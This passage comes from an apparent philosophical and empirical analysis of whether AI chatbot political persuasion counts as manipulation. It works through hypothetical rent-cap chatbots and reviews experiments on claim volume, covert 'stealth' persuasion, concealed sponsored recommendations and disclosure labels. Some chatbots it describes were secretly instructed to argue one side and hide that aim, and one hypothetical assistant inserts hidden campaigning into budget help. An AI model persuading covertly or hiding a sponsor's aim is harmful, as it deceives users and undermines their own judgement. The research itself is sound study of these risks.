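The tone of a conversation is a poor guide to whether it persuades through a person's own judgement. Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, had three older language models reply to posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Nearly all the replies expressed trust in the other person, often with the phrase in the paper's title. In the human comments that had changed someone's mind, trust was the second rarest of nine social signals. Paid raters thought the models'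 replies more likely to change the poster's view in 83 percent of comparisons, though they were guessing about someone else's mind. The models produced this language of mutual understanding after a prompt that only gave them one chance to change the poster's view.

A definition that McKenna, in *Sophistry on Steroids?*, takes from Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas is more precise. One person rationally persuades another of a view when four things are true:

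1. The persuader brings the other person to adopt the view.
2. The persuader does this only by providing reasons for it.
3. The other person adopts the view because they recognise some of those reasons.
4. The persuader intends all of this.

McKenna treats the people behind a chatbot as the persuaders, because the chatbot itself may have no intentions. But a sponsor may never see the reasons the chatbot gives. McKenna suggests it could be enough that the sponsor intends people to be persuaded by some reasons or other. This standard seems too lenient, because a sponsor who doesn't know what the chatbot is arguing can't stop using an argument that turns out to be unsound.

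### Whose reasons count?

The main objection to the rational-agency account is that "reasons" can mean several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists eight notions of reason, including subjective, objective and moral ones, and argues that the account is hard to evaluate until its defenders say which one they mean. Whether someone voting on the rent cap has been manipulated depends partly on which notion is used.

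If a voter's reasons are defined as whatever counts in favour of a choice given what she now believes and wants, a chatbot can appeal to her reasons and still take advantage of her. Suppose a tenant wrongly thinks the measure would freeze her rent altogether. The chatbot notices, doesn't correct her, and talks about what she could do with the money. Voting yes makes sense given her beliefs, so on this definition the chatbot has done nothing wrong.

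In a grimmer example from Gorin, James will inherit money from his cousin Jacques, who has concluded after long reflection that life would not be worth living if God did not exist. James presents him with the strongest arguments for atheism. Jacques accepts them and kills himself. James manipulates Jacques even though Jacques reasons consistently from his own beliefs.

Suppose instead the reasons are objective, and hold whether or not the voter knows about them. This accounts for the tenant's mistake, because the measure won't freeze her rent whatever she believes. But it creates a different problem if the objective reasons include the right answer on rent control. Economists, tenants and landlords disagree about that answer, so each side could say the other's campaign leads voters away from what they have most reason to do. Accusing the other side of manipulation would then only restate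 the disagreement about the policy.

The moral reading has odd results too. A rent cap affects other people, including landlords and anyone who will be looking for a flat in five years. But if only moral reasons counted, a chatbot that told a tenant how much money she would save might be distracting her from what mattered. Most campaigns appeal to voters' interests, and voters are entitled to consider them. Counting only self-interest would make an appeal to the voter's conscience look like interference.

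The most workable reading combines the voter's own values with accurate facts. Her reasons are then the considerations she would accept if she understood what the measure did and had time to think. The tenant who expects a freeze has been misled, because she would drop that reason if someone told her about the 4 percent. Two well-informed voters can still weigh savings against new building differently without either having been manipulated. The drawback is that nobody can observe what a voter would think under better conditions. Researchers have to estimate it, for instance by giving people corrections and more time and seeing whether they change their minds.

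### A claim every 23 seconds

The finding that chatbots persuade more when they make more claims is a good test of the account. More claims may give voters more reasons to weigh, though this is less certain when the claims arrive quickly.

In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the full-speed AI wrote about 294 words per reply over an average of 6.5 exchanges, or roughly 1,900 words in all. It made about 37 fact-checkable claims. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so the AI made a new claim about every 23 seconds on average.

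Each exchange took about 129 seconds (14 minutes divided by 6.5 exchanges) and contained between five and six claims. Someone who reads 240 words a minute would need about 73 seconds to read the reply, leaving less than a minute to think about the claims and type an answer. The exchanges with the AI may have been faster still, because the 14-minute figure also covers conversations with humans, who took much longer to reply.

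The conversation ended automatically only after four minutes of inactivity, so a careful reader had time to stop and think. But looking up a study on rent control takes longer than reading a sentence about it, and nobody could have checked more than a few of the 37 claims.

### Three explanations

Hackenburg and colleagues mention three possible reasons why the number of claims predicts persuasion, and their data do not settle which is right.

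In one kind of persuasion, each claim adds a little to the case, as it should in rational persuasion. A voter learns that a rent cap would save her money, then that it would make her rent predictable, then that it would make her less likely to move, and each claim persuades her a little more.

Making more claims may also persuade because one of them is more likely to suit the person. A voter may not care about predictable rents but care a lot about keeping her children at the same school, and a chatbot that makes 37 claims is more likely to mention schools than one that makes 12. This is also compatible with rational persuasion if the claim suits her because it is relevant to her life, but not if she simply has a weakness for a particular bad argument.

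The remaining explanation is that people treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. The voter weighs few or none of the claims, but sees that there are many and concludes that the chatbot must be right.

The number of arguments for a policy can be evidence in its favour. If a friend looked into rent caps with an open mind and came back with thirty points in favour and four against, the count would give you some reason to support them. A campaign chatbot's count is very little evidence, because the chatbot was instructed to argue for one side. The landlords' association could run the same model and get just as many claims against the measure. A voter persuaded by the count has not recognised any of the reasons in the way Mitchell and Douglas's definition requires.

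### What the evidence can tell us

The AI's persuasive effect grew more slowly than the number of claims it made. The full-speed AI made about three times as many claims as the slowed one (37 against 12), but its effect was only about 40 percent larger, at roughly 14 points against 10. If every claim had added the same amount, the effect would have roughly tripled. Hackenburg and colleagues plotted persuasion against the logarithm of the number of claims, a scale on which going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40.

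We would expect diminishing returns if people were waiting for a claim that suited them. Suppose each claim has a 5 percent chance of being the one that matters to a given voter. The chance that at least one of 12 claims does so is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent. With 37 claims, about three times as many, the chance is 1 − 0.95³⁷, or 85 percent, which is less than double. But the other explanations can produce the same pattern. Later claims may be weaker or repeat earlier ones, and a person who only has a sense of how much evidence there is will notice the difference between 2 claims and 10 more easily than between 30 and 38.

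Hackenburg and colleagues found evidence against one nonrational explanation, that the AI persuades by sounding certain. It used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders did, and adjusting for such language did not reduce its advantage. But after they adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between AI and human persuaders was too small to distinguish from zero.

The AI's lead over humans was also larger among people who knew less about the issue beforehand (7.0 points, compared with 5.4 among those who knew more). People who know less have more to learn, so we should expect a larger effect on them if the claims work as reasons. The difference alone therefore doesn't show that uninformed people are impressed by the quantity of claims.

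Researchers can also test how much facts matter by removing them. In experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, reported in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues told some chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. When a chatbot used facts to argue for the Canadian Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre, the share of people who said they would vote for him rose by 7.2 percentage points over the conversation, compared with 2.5 points when it argued without them. Lin and colleagues found no clear difference in vote choice between the two kinds of chatbot for his opponent Mark Carney or for either candidate tested in Poland. Facts may still have made a difference in those cases, because a yes-or-no question about voting can miss smaller changes of opinion.

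The Poilievre result suggests that factual content matters, at least sometimes, because a chatbot told to avoid facts can still write at length and be friendly. But that instruction removes both the evidence and the appearance of having a lot of it, so people who judged a case by how much evidence it seemed to contain would also have been less impressed.

Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that long, fast messages also persuade by giving people less chance to think of objections. Slowing the AI down gave people more time to object and made it less persuasive, but it also reduced the number of claims the AI made, so either change could explain the drop in persuasion.

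Psychologists have found that opinions tend to fade faster when people adopt them without much thought. If the AI had persuaded people by overwhelming them, its effect should have faded faster than that of the human persuaders. Instead, 14 percent of the AI's effect remained after 5 to 10 months, compared with 5 percent of the humans'. This is only weak evidence that people had thought about what the AI wrote, because the estimate for the human persuaders is imprecise. Anywhere from none to about a quarter of their effect could have remained.

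### Judging version B

Version B of the rent-cap chatbot makes a dozen true claims per reply, about twice as many as the AI made in the experiments.

On the rational-agency account, version B is legitimate if its claims persuade by adding reasons or by eventually reaching one that matters to the voter. It is manipulative if people mistake the number of claims for the strength of the case and the sponsor chose the pace for that reason. A sponsor who had never thought about this effect would be careless, but not manipulative as Hanna, Gorin and Renzo describe it, since all three require some kind of intent. The sponsor would find it harder to plead carelessness after seeing a test in which voters were just as persuaded when they had taken in almost none of the claims.

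Version B mostly doesn't count as manipulation under the bypass account, because the voter knows who is arguing and why, and she reads the claims consciously. But the philosopher Alan Strudler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counts it as manipulation to change someone's behaviour through a process that works only because the person is unaware of it. Version B would meet that description if the number of claims swayed the voter and would have stopped swaying her once she noticed.

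On the trickery account, whether this is manipulation depends on what faulty state the voter ends up in. Every claim is true, so no single one gives her a false belief. But she could still conclude that the case must be strong because the list is so long, mistaking a bad reason for a good one. Some defenders of this account would also require that the sponsor know the reason is bad.

So all three accounts could give reason to condemn version B if people are responding to sheer quantity, but they give little reason otherwise. On present evidence, it would be wrong to call version B manipulative merely because it is fast. But it treats voters less well than a slower chatbot would, because it leaves them less able to check what they read. A sponsor who wanted voters to judge the arguments could easily offer a shorter answer or let them go through the claims one at a time.

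### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could find out which explanation is right by varying the number of claims without changing the length or speed of the messages. They would begin with forty true and relevant claims about the rent cap. A week before the conversation, they would ask each participant how much she cares about topics such as schools, savings and new building. They would then randomly assign participants to one of four chatbots, or to a control group that talks about something else.

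The first chatbot would make five of the forty claims, picked at random, and explain them at length. The second would also make five, picked to match what the participant cares about. The third would make all forty briefly. The fourth would make five random claims and add thirty-five true but trivial facts, such as the number of pages in the measure. Everyone would read the same number of words at the same pace.

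| What the chatbot writes | If each claim adds a reason | If one claim has to suit the person | If quantity is taken as strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five random claims | Small effect | Small effect | Small effect |
| Five matched claims | Small to medium effect | Large effect | Small effect |
| All forty claims | Large effect | Large effect | Large effect |
| Five claims and thirty-five trivial facts | Small effect | Small effect | Large effect |

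The experiment would need only about 2,000 people, split into five groups of 400. That would give a four-in-five chance of detecting a 4-point difference between two groups, which is roughly the gap between the full-speed and slowed AI. This assumes that answers have a standard deviation of 20 points after the researchers adjust for people's initial views.

The results might well be mixed, since some people could be weighing the reasons while others are swayed by how many there are. To see how much the number matters, the researchers could tell half of each group beforehand that the same chatbot can produce just as many claims against the measure. This warning might make anyone more cautious, but if it reduced the effect of forty claims by a larger share than the effect of five, the most likely reason would be that people had been relying on the number of claims.

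## Influence that avoids reasoning or is hidden

The woman who asks version D for help with her household budget doesn't know that anybody is campaigning, whereas a voter overwhelmed by version B's dozen claims per reply knows that a campaign is sending them. Many people would call version D the clearest case of manipulation among the six, and the bypass account seems to fit it well. But philosophers disagree about what manipulation bypasses, and on some answers the account covers almost nothing that a chatbot does. In experiments, hiding an attempt to persuade tends to weaken it, and telling people what a chatbot is trying to do can remove about half of its effect.

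### Influence without any deliberation

On the strictest version of the account, a manipulator changes what people do without any input from their reasoning. The usual example is a subliminal advertisement that flashes a message to drink Coke too briefly for people to notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds hypnosis and behavioural conditioning, and points out that popular accounts wildly exaggerate how well these methods work. The philosopher Eric Cave has a related idea, "motive manipulation", which means appealing to motives that people aren't conscious of having.

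Such methods would be manipulative if they worked, but a definition of manipulation based on them is too narrow because hardly anything else meets it. Irving's exaggerating, nagging and sulking, for example, all leave Tonya able to think about what to do.

*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) gives a counterexample to the view that manipulation always bypasses reasoning. Jones is running for president and needs religious conservatives' votes. He regularly quotes Scripture when he argues for his policies, although he very much doubts that God exists. Some religious voters conclude that he is like them and vote for him. Jones has plausibly manipulated these voters, but he hasn't bypassed their reasoning. They have to notice the quotations, infer that he shares their faith and treat that as a reason to support him. Jones would have had no reason to quote Scripture if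 he had thought they couldn't make this inference.

One could reply that Jones corrupts the voters' reasoning even though he doesn't avoid it, which is how the rational-agency and trickery accounts would explain the case. A defender of the bypass account has to say instead that the voters fail to notice something, most obviously Jones's disbelief.

### Hidden influence

The political theorist Alan Ware suggested in 1981 that manipulation is influence that works in ways the person doesn't know about or understand. This definition seems too broad, since people seldom know why one good argument moved them and another didn't.

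*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation more carefully, as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. A cafeteria manager who puts the healthier food at eye level is plausibly manipulating the customers, because the arrangement works outside their awareness. A nutrition label isn't manipulative, because it gives them information to consider.

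On this view, hiding an influence matters because people can allow for influences they know about. A shopper who knows that a salesman works on commission can discount his praise for the expensive model. The word "easily" also matters for chatbots, because the voter talking to version D could ask several other chatbots about her budget and compare the answers, but she would have to suspect something first.

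The main objection is that many familiar kinds of manipulation, such as nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, are hard not to notice. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who openly guilt-trip others have usually tried and failed to hide what they were doing, and so have only attempted manipulation. This fits some cases, but not a teenager who asks for a new phone forty times. It doesn't fit version E either. That version openly asks the voter to imagine having let her neighbour down, so if it is manipulative, concealment isn't the reason.

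*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their paper, challenges the link they draw between manipulation and loss of autonomy. It argues that a manipulated person can still be fully autonomous, and that only empirical research can show whether manipulative technology makes people lose their autonomy.

Alan Strudler's condition, mentioned earlier with version B, is narrower because it covers only influence that depends on the person being unaware of it. Strudler offers it as one sufficient condition for manipulation, not a full definition, so open guilt trips can still count as manipulative. Researchers can test whether an influence meets the condition by telling people about the influence and measuring how much of the effect remains.

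### Hidden aims

Other philosophers think that influence can be manipulative even when it is visible, as long as the aim behind it is hidden. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. This explains why Jones's Bible quotations are manipulative even though everyone can hear them.

It also explains the case of Green, another of Gorin's candidates, who is running for president only to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Green knows that she can't win on that issue, so she asks polling experts which other positions are popular, adopts them and argues for them persuasively. Suppose these policies are also the right ones, and voters support her because of them. Their reasoning about the policies is sound, yet Green seems to have manipulated them, because she promoted those policies only to get elected.

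The teenager who keeps asking for a phone is also a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden, since what the teenager wants is clear. Gregory Whitfield's definition requires only that manipulators use methods that obscure their intentions and let them deny having them. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies, it isn't obvious that nagging or peer pressure works only when people can plausibly deny what they want.

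Some hidden aims are also harmless. A canvasser may hope that the campaign will offer her a permanent job, and voters lose nothing by not knowing. A hidden aim seems to matter when knowing it would give the listener a reason to weigh the message differently. By this test, Jones's disbelief matters, and so does a company's support for the ballot measure that its chatbot mentions.

### Nonrational influence

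Joseph Raz describes manipulation more broadly, as something that "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". On this reading, someone can manipulate a person by bringing something nonrational into their deliberation, even without hiding anything or preventing them from deliberating. This would include open guilt trips.

Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason would also cover a lot of ordinary moral argument. Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule asks the listener to imagine being on the receiving end, and may change the listener's mind more through feeling than through facts. Counting fitting emotions as part of reasoning avoids this result, but it requires a way to tell fitting emotions from unfitting ones, which the definition was supposed to provide.

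For chatbots, the most useful versions of the bypass account are therefore those about hidden influence and hidden aims. Both raise the factual question of how much a chatbot can change people's minds without their realising that it is trying to.

### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something very close to version D. They built a chatbot service with the usual features of ChatGPT or Claude and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks so they would get to know and trust it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

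In the stealth group, the chatbot had a confidential instruction to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. It was to do this at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only where the subject came up naturally, such as when someone asked about jobs or taxes. The other two groups used the same chatbot without this instruction. After eight weeks, one of those groups had a single conversation about UBI in which a chatbot argued against their view throughout.

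Velez and colleagues chose universal basic income (UBI) because they expected opinions about it to be easy to move and because many everyday topics lead to it. Even so, eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion by only 0.034 SD, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while one overt conversation moved it by 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points. The stealth effect is barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95 percent confidence interval from zero to 0.069 SD. The researchers also treated a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month as a ballot measure. The overt conversation shifted this hypothetical vote by 21 percentage points, while stealth persuasion shifted it by 1 point, which could easily be chance.

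One reason is that the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up UBI. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to come across an argument about UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics news story and some suggested questions about money to the service for all three groups, and by the end the share had reached 60 percent. The chatbot mentioned UBI in about 3.4 percent of the stealth group's conversations. Since the researchers were paying people to have at least ten conversations a week, ordinary users might come across even fewer of these arguments.

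The rarity of the arguments doesn't fully explain the small effect. Assignment to the stealth group made people 51 percentage points more likely to encounter at least one argument for the chatbot's assigned side. If it affected only the people who encountered one as a result, the effect on them was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or 0.07 SD, only a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. The third of participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further.

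The stealth persuasion was well hidden, though not perfectly. Compared with the control group, the stealth group agreed more that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and that it felt biased (by 0.12 SD). They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they trusted it just as much and used it just as often during the experiment. The overt conversation raised people's sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade them by 1.55 SD, about twelve times as much as the stealth conversation did.

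### Why the experiment does not isolate concealment

The two treatments differed in several ways besides concealment, so concealment alone may not explain why the hidden one was ten times less persuasive.

| | Stealth persuasion | Overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Who met an argument about UBI | 60 percent of the group | Everyone, by design |
| Words in sentences naming UBI (median per conversation) | 54 | 212 |
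| What the person was attending to | Usually something else | UBI |
| When researchers measured opinion | At the end of eight weeks | Right after the conversation |
| Effect on opinion | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |

A passing remark about UBI in a conversation about job applications would probably have had little effect even if the chatbot had announced its purpose. Some of the effect also seems to have faded before the final survey. Among people who had an opening for UBI within a day of that survey, the stealth effect was 0.099 SD, about three times the overall figure. But Velez and colleagues looked at this group only after the fact, and its members may differ from other participants in other ways.

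A side experiment on the same service gives a better idea of the effect of concealment. In July 2026, before the main experiment, the researchers gave the chatbot confidential instructions about social media and mental health, either to argue that social media is beneficial and never reveal that it was taking a side, or to give a balanced account. They then paid participants to discuss social media with it.

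The slanted chatbot moved opinion 0.168 SD further than the balanced one. This is about five times the effect of stealth persuasion on UBI, although the chatbot's aim was just as secret. The difference was still 0.10 SD after three weeks but was no longer detectable by nine weeks. The researchers did not register this analysis in advance, and views about social media may be easier to change than views about UBI. Still, the effect was most likely larger because people were paying attention to the topic and read much more about it.

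The side experiment also shows that the label "overt" can be misleading. Its conversations were openly about social media, so they count as overt persuasion, but the participants didn't know that the chatbot favored one side. Voters can likewise know what a conversation is about without knowing its aim.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) varied concealment more directly in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, though with shoppers rather than voters. They had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. When a chatbot tried to persuade people to pick sponsored books, 61.2 percent did. When the chatbot was also instructed to hide what it was doing, 40.7 percent did, and people's accuracy at identifying the promoted books fell from 17.9 to 9.5 percent.

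A chatbot that has to avoid suspicion probably can't make its strongest pitch, so concealment seems to reduce its influence. But the hidden version still worked better than listing the sponsored books first, which led 26.8 percent of people to choose one.

### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

Researchers can isolate the effect of people's ignorance by keeping the messages the same and changing only what people know about them. This is also the way to apply Strudler's condition, because an influence that works only because people are unaware of it should stop working when they find out.

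The simplest disclosure, telling people that an AI wrote what they are reading, makes very little difference to how much it persuades them. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) describes a July 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message supporting one of four policies. The researchers told some people that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points, with no significant difference between the groups. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6 percent believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain why the label had so little effect.

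People may already know they are talking to an AI without a label. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. People moved 12.6 points towards its position without a label, and 13.1 points with a prominent label before the conversation and a banner during it. Almost everyone said afterwards that they had talked to an AI, whether or not they had seen a label.

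People may even be easier to persuade when they know they are talking to a machine. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments on questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to a person, though a language model wrote all the replies. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. They saw little point in trying to change the mind of something that had either no opinions or fixed ones.

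Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, reports a related result from Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek. People were more open to an argument against their own view when they believed an AI had produced it, partly because they assumed an AI doesn't intend to persuade anyone. That assumption is wrong when a chatbot has a political sponsor, and a label that reads only "AI-generated" doesn't correct it.

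### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group of participants both the AI label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which told it to argue for a particular side, use facts and evidence, and conceal that it was trying to persuade. The chatbot behaved the same way with all groups because it had no information about what each participant had seen. The third group moved only 6.3 points, about half as far as the others.

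All three groups already had a hint about the chatbot's purpose, because the researchers presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. So naming the campaign, as versions A, B, C, E and F do, may not be enough to make voters keep the chatbot's purpose in mind. But the fuller disclosure also revealed that the chatbot had been told to hide its goal, which would make anyone wary. The experiment can't show how much of the drop came from that detail. Version A has no such instructions, so an equally full disclosure might cause a smaller drop.

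In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned people that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, such warnings reduced persuasion by 48 percent. In one experiment, also telling some people which side the chatbot would argue for made no significant difference. The warnings didn't noticeably reduce trust in AI overall, which suggests that people were responding to the particular risk rather than turning against the technology.

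Suspicion about political bias has a smaller effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who held an economic view that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial. ChatGPT tried to change their minds in three rounds of messages. Before the conversation, some people read that ChatGPT had learned from sources skewed towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message reduced persuasion by 28 percent, and the share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4 to 22.1 percent. People who saw it stayed engaged, writing more and arguing back more, which is the opposite of how Tomaino's participants treated an AI.

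*Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a very small experiment, found the largest proportional drop. In it, 24 people talked with a chatbot that sometimes adapted to their physiological signals. This sensing raised their ratings of the chatbot's persuasiveness by 1.42 points when they didn't know about it, but by only 0.33 points after the researchers told them. The evidence is weak because the ratings measure how persuasive the chatbot seemed, and the informed conversations always came last.

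### What a drop in persuasion means

In the political experiments, half or more of the effect usually remained after the disclosure. Taken literally, Strudler's condition therefore excludes most of these chatbots, since they don't work only because people are unaware. But an average could hide differences between people. If disclosure halved the average shift, it may have halved everyone's shift, or it may have made half of the people immune and left the rest as they were. In the second case, the chatbot would have worked on the people who became immune only because they were unaware.

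The part of the effect that disappears isn't necessarily manipulative either. DiGiuseppe and Robison instructed ChatGPT to stay truthful and to argue for the position most economists hold, and people still resisted it more once they suspected it of bias. Some of that resistance may have been excessive. Telling people that their doctor earns a bonus for each vaccination would presumably make her less persuasive, even if her advice were good.

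But some discounting is sensible. Suppose an adviser who seems impartial tells a tenant how much a rent cap would save her and mentions no drawbacks. She can reasonably infer that the adviser knows of no serious ones. If the adviser turns out to support the cap, she can infer very little from the same silence and should give the case less weight, even though it is all still true. So when disclosure weakens a one-sided argument, part of the reason may be that people had mistaken an advocate for a neutral source.

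### When knowing does not help

Some influence looks manipulative even when people are warned about it. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues while an AI suggested how to continue their sentences. The suggestions favoured one side, and the writers' attitudes moved towards it, further than those of people who only read the suggestions as ordinary text. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the effect. The Transmitter reports that most participants described the suggestions as "reasonable and balanced".

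Susser and colleagues' definition handles the writing assistant better than Strudler's condition does. Strudler's condition might seem to clear the assistant, because its influence doesn't depend on people being ignorant of the bias. But participants may have known that the suggestions leaned one way without realising that they were persuading themselves of a view by typing it. Susser and colleagues' definition asks whether people could easily become aware of what is influencing them, and a general warning may not be enough for that.

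The book buyers are a simpler example of people not using what they were told. Salvi and colleagues warned one group that the chatbot would promote certain books and marked those books "Sponsored". In this group, 55.5 percent still chose a sponsored book, not significantly fewer than the 61.2 percent who did so without the warning. They identified what the chatbot had promoted with only 35.1 percent accuracy. Many may never have connected the label with the chatbot's advice. Others may have liked the book, since most of those who had preferred it to a dollar in cash still did after the researchers explained everything.

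A company can disclose an influence without making people aware of it. Whether an ordinary user can take the influence into account matters more for judging manipulation than whether the company disclosed it.

### How people judge AI outreach

Campaigns have a reason not to be open, because people dislike what openness reveals. In early 2026, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to think of a political issue that mattered to them. Each person then read about an opposing campaign that wanted to contact people about that issue. The description randomly varied whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade people, and whether it used a human or a chatbot.

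On seven-point scales, people rated outreach about half a point less acceptable when it aimed to persuade, and about half a point less acceptable when a chatbot did it. The aim to persuade increased the perceived threat to their freedom by 0.87 points in the United States and 0.79 in Britain, while the use of AI increased it by only 0.19 and 0.27 points. Using a chatbot made no detectable difference to how willing people were to take part, so they may object to AI canvassing and still reply to it.

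These ratings are useful evidence of what voters consider fair, but they are a poor way to detect manipulation. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people the chatbot's instructions, those people rated the conversation 0.62 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale than people who had talked to the same chatbot without seeing them, and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign. Relying on such ratings would therefore mean judging a persuader more leniently the better it hid its purpose.

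### Judging version D

In Version D, the voter can think about the remark on her budget and disagree with it, so it isn't manipulation on the strictest version of the bypass account. On the hidden-aim version it clearly is, since the assistant appears only to be helping with her budget while its owner is also trying to win her vote. It also meets Susser and colleagues' definition if her trust in the assistant counts as a weakness that the owner exploits. That seems fair, because she trusts it to help with her budget and has no reason to expect it to campaign. Whether it meets Strudler's condition is unknown, because nobody has tested how much of their effect such remarks would keep if users knew the owner's aim.

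On the rational-agency account, the remark is a respectable reason, because it is accurate as far as it goes and a tenant's budget is relevant to how she votes on rent. The problem is the extra weight she gives it because she thinks it comes from a neutral source. She may take the assistant's silence about new building to mean that there is nothing to worry about, and the owner is counting on that kind of trust. This is manipulation in Massimo Renzo's sense, because the owner uses her ability to respond to reasons to make her respond to them badly. If she would have given the remark the same weight coming from an open supporter of the cap, her judgement has worked properly, and the owner has only attempted to manipulate her.

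The answer is simpler on the trickery account. The voter has a false belief about whom she is dealing with and mistakes advocacy for advice. She can make this mistake without being told anything false about rent, and the owner knows she is making it.

All three accounts therefore give good reason to condemn version D, but on each of them disclosure would remove most of the objection. If the assistant wrote, just before the remark, that the company running it supports the rent cap, the voter might be annoyed to find political advertising in her budget, but she would know how to treat it. A line in the terms of service would not help, because she would be no more likely to think of the company's position when she read the remark.

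None of this depends on whether version D changes many votes, because even a failed attempt to undermine someone's reasoning is a process harm. The experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that version D would change very few. The size of the effect does matter for how much danger hidden persuasion poses to elections. Velez and colleagues point out that even small effects could matter in a close race, and that a determined company could train a model to persuade instead of only instructing it to.

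They also point out that hidden persuasion has to show up in what a chatbot writes. A voter who sees only one conversation has nothing to compare it with, but independent auditors could ask the chatbot the same questions every month and notice when its answers began to favour one side.

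## False claims and bad arguments presented as good ones

Version C of the rent-cap chatbot is open about who runs it, but some of what it writes is false. It tells the voter that a rent cap cut homelessness by a third in a city that does not exist. The trickery account seems to fit this case well, since it defines manipulation as leading someone into a faulty mental state, and a false belief is the clearest example. But most versions of the account describe a manipulator who knows that what they offer is flawed, and nobody behind version C knows that the city is invented.

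### What it takes to trick someone

In *Manipulatory Politics* (1980), Robert Goodin poses two questions about an influence, both quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Is it deceptive, and does it go against the "putative will" of the people subject to it, meaning what we can presume they want? A surprise party is deceptive but not manipulative on this test, because most people are glad to have one. It is harder to presume what an undecided voter wants. We can't say she wants to vote no, but she presumably doesn't want a claim about an imaginary city to decide her vote.

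Goodin's idea of deception covers more than lies. It includes overloading people with information until they are desperate for a way to make sense of it, and then supplying one. Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, gives the example of a member of Congress who recites obscure programmes and acronyms, then holds up a chart with a single red line pointing down. Version B could also be called deceptive in this sense if it followed its dozens of claims with one simple conclusion.

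In 1996 Robert Noggle extended the idea from beliefs to other states of mind. He argued that there are norms for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that manipulating someone means trying to make their states of mind fall short of those norms. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion does if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short if someone dwells on something that matters little to the choice, so on this view a chatbot could manipulate a voter by keeping her thinking about one landlord's yacht.

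Claudia Mills's 1995 account of manipulation fits political argument best. She says a manipulator knowingly disguises bad reasons as good ones, or faulty arguments as sound ones. Barnhill objects that this leaves out people who bake cookies before showing their house to buyers, because a pleasant smell isn't a disguised reason. The objection matters less for chatbots, which mostly use arguments.

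Barnhill's 2014 definition adds the condition that manipulation makes someone fall short of these ideals in ways that are typically, or in the present context probably, not in their self-interest. She uses two fictional cases to show why it matters. In one, Dick Cheney gets George W. Bush to approve torture and invade Iraq by flattering his image of himself as a tough cowboy. In the other, Karl Rove gets the same decisions by telling Bush that looking tough will help him win re-election. Both men lead Bush to decide badly, but Barnhill thinks only Cheney manipulates him, because Rove appeals to something Bush wants for himself.

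Barnhill's condition works less well for voting. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a comfortable tenant that economists agree the cap won't reduce new building. She had been worried about people who will need flats later, but now she votes with a clear conscience for the cap, which saves her money. The false belief serves her interests, as reassuring beliefs about how our choices affect other people often do. She still has a complaint, because she was trying to vote fairly and the chatbot prevented it. So a definition of manipulation for political speech should leave the condition out.

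### Whose standard makes a belief faulty

Mills and Noggle (1996) judge manipulation by whether the influencer regards the belief or reason as faulty. Jason Hanna and Cass Sunstein hold that it must actually be faulty. Barnhill used the influencer's standard in an early draft but left it out of her 2014 definition, and she suggests that people use the word "manipulation" inconsistently on this point.

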